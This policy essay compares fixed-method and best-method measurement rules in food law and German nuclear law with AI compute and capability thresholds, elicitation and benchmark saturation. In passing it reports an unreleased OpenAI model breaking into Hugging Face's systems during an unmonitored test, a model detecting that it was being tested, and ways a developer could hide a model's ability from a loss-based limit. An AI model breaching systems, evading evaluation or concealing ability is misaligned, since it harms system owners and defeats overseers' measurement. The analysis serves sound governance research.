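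A best-method rule makes this kind of design work riskier, since nobody can tune a product to a test that doesn't exist yet. Anti-doping officials store samples partly for that reason. But the rule also discourages better testing by anyone whose own results can be used against them. Suppose a food company in the model can buy an instrument with a limit of 0.03 µg/kg. Under a best-method rule, the new instrument would show that 23 percent of the company's output is unlawful. With its old instrument, which has a limit of 0.3 µg/kg, the company would find violations in only 1.2 percent and could honestly report the rest as clean. It is better off keeping the old instrument, and better off still if nobody develops the new one.

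Under a fixed-method rule, the company could use the better instrument to find the source of the contamination without creating evidence of a breach. But it would have no legal reason to do so, and a company that supplies the official test has a reason to keep that test weak, as with carbadox.

Neither kind of rule gives the companies being tested much reason to improve the tests, but a best-method rule, unlike a fixed-method rule, counts improvements made by others. A university or a rival can change the outcome by inventing a better test, and an instrument maker can sell one to every official laboratory. For example, the method that exposed nitrofurans in imported shrimp came from an EU research project, not from exporters. A best-method rule therefore works better where public authorities do the testing than where companies test themselves and report the results.

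### Who decides when the test changes?

Under a best-method rule, the test can change without any legislator or agency approving the change or even noticing it. A dynamic reference is less abrupt, because the test changes only when someone publishes a new edition. But if the publisher is a private body, it can change the law by publishing one.

US federal agencies may not use dynamic references, which automatically adopt each new version of a technical document. Bremer thinks the ban is right because agencies should judge each version themselves, since a new version may not serve the public even if the old one did. Automatic updating also deprives the public of its chance to comment, and may hand a private organisation powers that Congress gave to the agency. But under the ban, every update requires a new rulemaking. The US workplace safety agency has complained that the standards in its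 rules "quickly become out of date", and that employers then have trouble finding a copy of the old edition. EPA's reviews of drinking-water limits, held every six years, show how long a fixed number can last when changing it takes so much work.

The objection to delegation succeeded against Pennsylvania's 1996 law. Pellegrini explained that legislators may leave details to others if they make the basic policy choices themselves and give adequate standards for filling in the rest. The law gave the AMA no guidance. The state's Supreme Court agreed in 2017 and struck down the whole section on impairment ratings, according to Justia's *Protz v. Workers Compensation Appeals Board (majority)*. Then-Chief Justice Saylor (2017) agreed with the result in *Protz, M., Aplt. v. WCAB (Derry Area SD)*, but left room for a law under which legislators or officials reviewed each new edition.

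In 2018 the legislature named the sixth edition, second printing, and cut the threshold from 50 percent to 35 percent. A worker rated at 40 percent under the sixth edition would have lost total disability status under the old law but keeps it under the new one. The legislators chose the threshold and the measuring method together, which the old law had made impossible.

Injured workers have since attacked the new law for the opposite fault. Sherri Connelly, whose rating was 5 percent, argued that an edition nobody updates may become obsolete. Writing for the appeals court in August, McCullough (2026) rejected her argument in *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*. The court had already said in dozens of cases that legislators may adopt an existing text as their own. This reasoning answers the constitutional complaint, but the edition can still become obsolete.

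Other courts have accepted dynamic references. New Mexico's law also requires the "most recent edition" of the AMA guide. WorkCompWriter's *The AMA Is on Another Collision Course with Protz* (2020) notes that the state's Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1996. That court thought it impractical to expect legislators to write medical standards themselves.

### The Kalkar decision

The best-known defence of a law whose requirements change as science advances comes from Germany. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a nuclear plant only if the operator took every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In 1972 they issued a first permit for a plant at Kalkar with a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued.

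A higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia doubted that parliament could leave so much undecided, and asked the Federal Constitutional Court to rule. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978) records the objection that the licensing section, insofar as it allowed fast breeder reactors, breached the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law. If officials decide what science requires, they, rather than elected legislators, decide how much danger people living nearby must accept.

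In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law. The judges agreed that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, and found that it had done so by permitting nuclear power, including breeder reactors, and by setting the requirements for a licence. They considered officials better equipped than legislators to keep adjusting safety measures. Fixing those measures in rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety", whereas the open wording gave "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The judges accepted some legal uncertainty as a result, at least where parliament's only alternatives were unworkable rules or none. They added that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if new dangers emerged.

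The court also described three ways to tie a law to technical progress. A law can refer to "generally recognized technical rules". A judge then need only find out what most practitioners think, but the law lags behind the technology. A law can instead refer to the "state of the art", which removes the wait for general acceptance but makes the facts harder for a court to establish. Or, like the Atomic Energy Act, it can refer to existing scientific knowledge, which keeps the law closest to new findings. A best-method rule resembles this third form, while a rule that allows a new test only after a regulator approves it is closer to the first.

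*Kalkar* gives less support to best-method rules than this resemblance suggests. The German law tied precautions to what scientists knew about danger and did not demand zero risk. The judges allowed a licence even where nobody could rule out damage with certainty, provided that its probability was as low as possible. The worse the potential consequences, the lower that probability had to be. This reasoning is close to that behind the factor *k* in the model. It supports lowering a limit when scientists discover harm at a smaller dose, but not when they merely detect a smaller dose.

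The circumstances were also favourable because reactors are few and officials examine each one before it is built, so the operator learns what the law requires in time to comply. A shrimp exporter gets no such decision before shipping. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, partly because in Germany a public agency answerable to the courts judged what the science required, whereas in Pennsylvania a private association's new edition took effect without government review.

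The German Federal Constitutional Court later limited the argument. In its 2021 decision on climate law, it accepted that fixing details in a statute can harm fundamental rights where knowledge changes quickly. But it said this did not excuse parliament from legislating on emissions, because the law there had to make new developments possible rather than keep up with them.

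## How do AI capability thresholds specify their measurement today?

The judges in *Kalkar* accepted a moving standard because public officials would decide what science required. For AI models, the companies that develop them make most of those decisions. Legislators have mainly set *compute thresholds*, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are fixed-method rules because the law sets both the number and how to count it. Developers have written *capability thresholds*, which describe a dangerous ability in words and leave the choice of test open. Most of these are close to best-method rules.

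### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to test the model for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the higher American threshold to an executive order by President Biden. It adds that the EU can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk.

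A developer can estimate the number before training starts, without an agreed test of ability. But the law has to define which operations count, as the FDA's limit for glazed plates has to specify the leaching liquid. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. The AI Act's preamble also lists synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes.

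Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate synthetic text. The total for the same model is 9.5 × 10^25 if the synthetic text is excluded, just under California's threshold, and 10.5 × 10^25 if it is included, just over.

### Computation as a marker

Legislators limit computation because they think it tracks what a model can do. They are using it as a marker, like the breakdown product that inspectors measured in pig liver. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as developers find more efficient ways to train models.

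Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes

operations needed = 10^26 / *g*^*t*

The table shows how much the result depends on *g*.

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
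|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |

At the sixfold rate, what took 10^26 operations on the day SB 53 came into force took about 2 × 10^25 eleven months later.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. He still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research,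 since experiments and synthetic data also consume it.

Anthropic's count appears to match California's fairly well. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The clarification as relayed doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same models could have higher totals under the European method.

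Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations in training. If so, California's threshold still covers the models that matter most, though it misses others that were at the frontier a few months earlier.

Nesov's own estimates show how little outsiders can check. A common approximation for the original training is

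operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of the model's parameters that are active for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in training. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and 120 pieces of text per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^26. After the disclosure he revised his guesses to 450 billion and 60, which gives 7 × 10^25. Both sets of guesses were plausible, and they put the models on opposite sides of the line.

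According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish argued from the disclosure that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident at the software platform Hugging Face outside regulation. In that incident, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the platform's systems during a test.

Anthropic has favoured a lower threshold since June. Anthropic (2026) proposed covering models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks" and using revenue and spending to identify very large developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports the criteria as more than 10^25 operations, combined with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes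 Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he can't see their data. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about fifteen months of progress.

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Without such changes, both thresholds stay fixed while the capabilities they represent keep increasing.

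### Would another marker do better?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a better model, so developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He argued that loss summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

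Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss OpenAI published for its models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
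| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses of about 0.279 but index scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how it ends the first stage of training. To look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie. A limit on loss would also push developers towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models misbehaved less, but he calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely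 to detect that it was being tested.

Loss is also hard to use as a common limit because it is a method-defined quantity, whose value depends on the text the model has to predict. OpenAI measures it on its own code, which helps explain why its figures are around 0.9 and Anthropic's are below 0.3. The two companies would have to agree on a text before they could share a limit, and even then the relationship between loss and ability might change. 机器之心 cites an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

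### Thresholds written in words

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' safety frameworks specify in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training make a biological weapon. One way to test for this ability is to have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. The result depends on who the novices are, how long they get and how realistic the steps are, but the description of the ability doesn't specify any of these.

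OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can reach Critical in self-improvement by cutting the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months.

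Those dates fix the standard of comparison but leave the test open. Without them, the threshold would rise as public tools improved, because each new model would add little to what people already had. With the 2021 baseline, a model that only matches the free tools of 2026 could count as dangerous.

OpenAI's measurement clause is close to a pure best-method rule. Testers try to find everything their assumed adversary could get out of the model. They use its highest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". A *scaffold* is software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions for long tasks. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), testers should also try training it further, since anyone with the weights could do the same.

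Under its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do. It commits to watching for better techniques and repeating its tests "as needed", but sets no timetable.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A score that meets one indicates that a model may have reached a capability level, but doesn't decide the outcome by itself. A group of OpenAI leaders then weighs all the evidence and may ask for slower work, such as trials by human experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, says that some tests can only help show that a model is below a threshold. It also says that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

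AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to using a lower bound on a model's ability, because testing is meant to establish what the model cannot do. Treating doubtful cases as over the threshold partly answers this objection, but OpenAI still has to decide when a case is doubtful. Chemists can check a test by adding a known dose to a sample and seeing whether the test finds it, but AI testers seldom have a model whose full ability they already know, so they can't tell how much ability their tests might have missed.

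Other commitments leave similar room. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, since rewritten, had testers use model versions without safety training and account for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to use appropriate scaffolding, so that tests would also cover the systems people were likely to build with a model. The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter, requiring signatories' elicitation to be at least state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. That standard is closer to what the *Kalkar* judgment calls "existing scientific knowledge" than to what German law calls the state of the art.

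| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations and what counts towards them | Whether the Commission designates a smaller model |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations and what counts towards them | Ability, which plays no part in the definition |
| OpenAI's framework | The ability in words, with baselines of 2021 and 2024 | The tests, the tools and the weight of each result |
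| EU Code of Practice | A minimum standard for elicitation | Which techniques currently meet it |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August 2026 OpenAI thought its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its framework. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. The framework did not change between the two assessments. OpenAI also admitted that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated that model's capabilities. It said in August that it was rewriting the framework, and it appears not to have published a new version by early December.

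The US government may be moving towards a test that the public can't see. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear*, relaying an investigation by TechTimes, describes a classified benchmarking process under an executive order of June 2026, with five large developers helping to define the thresholds. It is hard to train a model for a secret test, but it would also be hard for a company outside that group to plan for one.

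### What happens at the top of a test's range?

METR's task suite shows how a good test can run out. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

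Suppose *b* is 1 and the longest tasks in the suite take 16 hours. A model with a 50-hour horizon would succeed on 76 percent of those tasks, and a model with a 100-hour horizon on 86 percent. If the suite has ten such tasks, the weaker model would solve about eight and the stronger about nine, and chance could easily reverse the order. The suite would barely distinguish the two models, even though one has twice the horizon of the other.

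METR ran into this problem within months. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks later, with an estimate of about 12 hours and a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval was so wide because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of those. A rule with a 24-hour threshold could not have been applied to Opus 4.6, because the interval extends far to both sides of 24 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, later in 2026, METR reported only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

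A result of "at least 16 hours" means the model's ability is too high for the test to measure, so it doesn't show whether the model is over a threshold set above the test's range. Chemists have the opposite problem with "not detected", which means there is too little of a substance for the instrument to measure.

To keep up, METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the new growth rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At those rates, horizons were doubling about every three and a half months instead of every seven or eight.

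In November METR released a much larger update. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer and others that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

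A threshold written in METR hours would therefore have the same problem Pennsylvania had with the AMA guide. If the law named the latest version, METR could change the threshold by publishing new tasks. If it named the early 2026 version, the result for the strongest models would always be "at least 16 hours".

### Tests that no longer rule anything out

A *rule-out test* is a set of tasks easier than the dangerous one. If a model fails them, the developer can conclude that the model is still some way from being able to do the dangerous task. If it passes, the developer learns only that the test can't rule out the danger.

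Ordinary benchmarks go through the same cycle. The newsletter Understanding AI traces it for MMLU, a set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

By February 2026 Anthropic had reached this point with its tests for automated AI research. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, stated that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, so they could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

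In the survey, employees judged the ability itself, which the old tests only approximated, and they knew the model from daily work. But they worked for the company that made it, and nobody knows how often such a group would fail to recognize that a model has the ability. Another laboratory could at least have repeated automated tests.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a broad index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it combines many benchmarks by *item response theory*, a technique from educational testing that places models and tests on one scale. In its simplest form,

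expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula also shows what saturation does. A small gain in capability raises the score 25 times as much when the model is at 50 percent as when it is at 99 percent. An index gets round this by adding harder benchmarks as the old ones fill up, and a model doesn't have to take every test.

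However, the index needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks, and it measures general ability. A model could be average overall but unusually good at designing pathogens. An index is therefore better for showing whether progress has sped up than whether a model has crossed a particular threshold.

Outside experts are another substitute. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had extensive access to the company. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't work out how a different assessor would have interpreted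 it.

### How much does the tester matter?

Even a test with plenty of room at the top gives different results to different testers. The simplest reason is the number of attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40 percent in ten attempts and 92 percent in fifty. A laboratory that tests each task once would report 5 percent. Someone attacking a computer system can see at once which attempt worked, so for that threat the relevant figure is the chance of success over many attempts.

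Better scaffolds also help. In Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted how AI agents would score on tests of software engineering, security and AI research, with separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast assumes an agent that nobody has optimised and that uses no extra computation while working. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they forecast that such agents would score 54 percent at the start of 2026 and the best agents 87 percent. They based the gap between these predictions on how far optimised agents had already outperformed unoptimised ones.

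The Opus 4.6 system card reports a test of speeding up computer code, for which Anthropic had set a threshold of a 300-fold improvement, meant to correspond to about 40 hours of expert work. The model passed the threshold with an experimental scaffold, reaching 427-fold, but fell below it with Anthropic's standard setup, where the improvement was less than half as large.

Further training can matter as much as tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, but o1 had much more reinforcement learning and scored 15.5 points higher on the capability index. Even those scores depend on the test setup. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so comparisons between the two companies probably favour Claude.

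The choice of tasks can change models' ranking as well as their scores. Suppose two models tie on a broad capability index, but one averages 80 percent and the other 60 when an employer tests them on its own work and grades the results by hand. A rule with a threshold of 75 percent on those tasks would cover only the first model, while a threshold on the index would cover both or neither. Another employer's work might produce a different gap or put the second model ahead.

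Measures of progress disagree too. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that growth in the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40 percent, six months later.

The largest discrepancy is between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At those ratios, a task length of 40 hours on benchmarks would correspond to a little over an hour at OpenAI and just under an hour at Google.

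Part of that gap comes from Naam's method, which converts index scores into time horizons beyond the range that METR had measured well. Part of it is real, because office tasks have unclear goals and missing information, while benchmark tasks come with everything a model needs. The office figure may be the better guide for a threshold on AI research. The benchmark is closer to the conditions of an attacker who can choose a well-defined target and check each attempt.

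## Would a fixed test or the best available test suit AI thresholds better?

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a model that could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company's network. OpenAI classified its model, GPT-5.5, as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack more often, but it crossed no threshold in Anthropic's policy, which had none for cybersecurity.

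In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use this pair to argue that developers should share a fixed test. The objection is that attackers will use better techniques than any fixed test allows for.

### The case for a fixed test

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard that every developer would apply and any developer could make stricter. The test is a simulated 32-step attack. The rule fixes the software that connects the model to the network, the number of attempts, and a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Safeguards become compulsory once the rate at which the model completes the attack is distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack.

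| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Under this rule, both April models would have needed safeguards. Ten attempts are too few to rank them, because chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six even if the two were equally able.

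The main attraction of a fixed test is that outsiders can repeat it, which they often can't do with developers' current evaluations. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites.

Companies can also plan around a fixed test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) prefers to define frontier AI by what systems can do, but concedes that imperfect proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

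A third argument is that a developer can't redefine a fixed threshold when its own model gets close. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. Many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, and some developers had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. If a developer states in advance how much risk it will accept, outsiders can at least see when it relaxes the standard.

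According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that "many models already" gave the kind of help described in its upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons, if the threshold was read literally. Anthropic said this reading didn't match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. It may well be right that the wording was poor, but a threshold constrains a developer little if the developer can reword it after its models have arguably crossed it.

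Staff surveys are open to a similar objection. In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees on Claude Opus 4.6, five initially answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months. The company contacted all five, and each then said they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The official result was none out of 16. Anthropic had reason to check, because several of the five had given inconsistent answers, but following up only the answers on one side of a threshold can move the result in only one direction.

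Fixed tests also show trends. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) could detect the recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss because the company had measured 13 models on the same set of its own code. If OpenAI had kept changing the code, nobody could have told whether progress had sped up or the test had become easier.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which is the closest thing to a proposed reference method for the industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses perplexity, which expresses the same quantity in a different form. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, though they would prefer other ways of slowing development. They think a company could game the metric, but less easily than a promise to write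 a convincing safety argument.

Their example of gaming follows from the formula. The loss on each token is

loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Whenever a Z appeared in the test text, *p* would be zero and the loss infinite, so the model would look hopeless. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones may exist. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to read the training code and perhaps train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. In other words, even a fixed metric may need some open-ended elicitation to keep it honest.

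### The case for the best available test

People who misuse a model don't have to follow the regulator's test protocol. OpenAI accounts for this in its framework by telling testers to use the best tools they have. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has argued that current models have large unexplored abilities. According to Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, his example is GPT-5.5, which disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős once it had enough scaffolding and computation. A test with ordinary amounts of both could easily have missed that ability.

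The simulated network attack gives more direct evidence. Anterola and colleagues report that performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, by up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. If that pattern holds, a model that averages 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million would average about 22 with a billion. A model that never completes the attack in the official test might complete it for someone who used ten times as many tokens.

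*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for leaving unclear whether a threshold assumes a novice or an expert attacker. Testers who assume a novice will underestimate the risk from an expert. Stelling and colleagues add that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even when the model hasn't changed.

The industry takes a flexible position in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which allows that any method may be valid if it rigorously connects evidence to conclusions about safety. However, the paper recommends using the same prompting techniques when comparing models. This amounts to using open-ended tests to find danger and standardised ones to compare models.

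A rule that requires the best available test is difficult to apply to AI because elicitation has no obvious end. A chemist can't detect anything below the noise of the instrument, but an AI tester can always buy more tokens. The rule therefore needs a fixed budget, sensibly based on what the attackers of concern could afford, which will differ between a criminal gang and a government.

### Do current tests miss danger or raise false alarms?

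As with food limits, a better test reduces mistakes only while the current one misses things that matter. Once the current test catches those things, a better one adds false alarms. Whether AI tests have reached that point seems to depend on the subject.

In cybersecurity, tests probably miss dangerous ability. Scores keep rising with the budget, and OpenAI has admitted underestimating the model that broke into Hugging Face. But success in a simulated network doesn't translate directly into success against real ones. Estimates of harm may also be too high. Anterola and colleagues put the extra damage from unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year, but they count no benefit from defenders using AI. About 73 percent of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they think AI already helps defenders most. They also chose most of the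 inputs themselves and call them illustrative. So there is fairly good evidence that tests understate ability, but only weak evidence on how much harm follows.

Biology tests are more likely to raise false alarms, because most of them measure knowledge. Making a weapon also takes materials, laboratory skill and a way to deliver it, and the attacker has to succeed at each stage. If, for example, a model raises the chance of adequate planning from 30 to 90 percent, but the chance of getting through all the remaining stages stays at 0.1 percent, the overall chance triples, from 0.03 to only 0.09 percent.

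Developers have tended to treat doubtful cases as dangerous. OpenAI, for example, applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But there are no agreed tests for the later stages, so a model that helped with those could go undetected. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too limited to set any numerical minimum for biology.

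Automated tests of AI research ability have been triggering early. Models improve fastest on tasks that software can check, and software can't check the choice of a research direction. Newsroom America reports that a METR update found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's tests in February 2026, when staff still thought it lacked judgement.

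Yet by October METR thought AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, though METR says its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine the evidence. An alarm that looked false in February may have been a warning several months in advance. Rejecting harmless nuts is simply a waste, because contaminated nuts don't become more poisonous every month. But when an ability keeps growing, an early alarm leads to some months of unnecessary safeguards and also gives people time to prepare. If the length of tasks that models can do grows tenfold a year, a test that triggers at a third of the level of concern is about six months early, and one that triggers at three times that level is about six months late.

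Anterola and colleagues would use the rate of AI progress as the threshold instead of task scores. They would establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. The rate of progress is closer to what people fear than task scores are, but this method can only detect an acceleration that has already begun.

### Where the comparison with chemistry fails

Capability has no unit like the microgram. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale of AI ability has steps of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. METR's time horizons are measured in minutes and hours, but their steps are unequal too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although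 both are tenfold increases.

The measured time horizons are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the speed at which horizons double barely changes under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves can shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if estimates of how long people take on tasks are systematically off by as much as people differ from each other. A model measured at 24 hours might have a true horizon of anywhere from 10 to 55 hours. That error would make a threshold set in hours unreliable, though a rule based on the rate of progress could still work.

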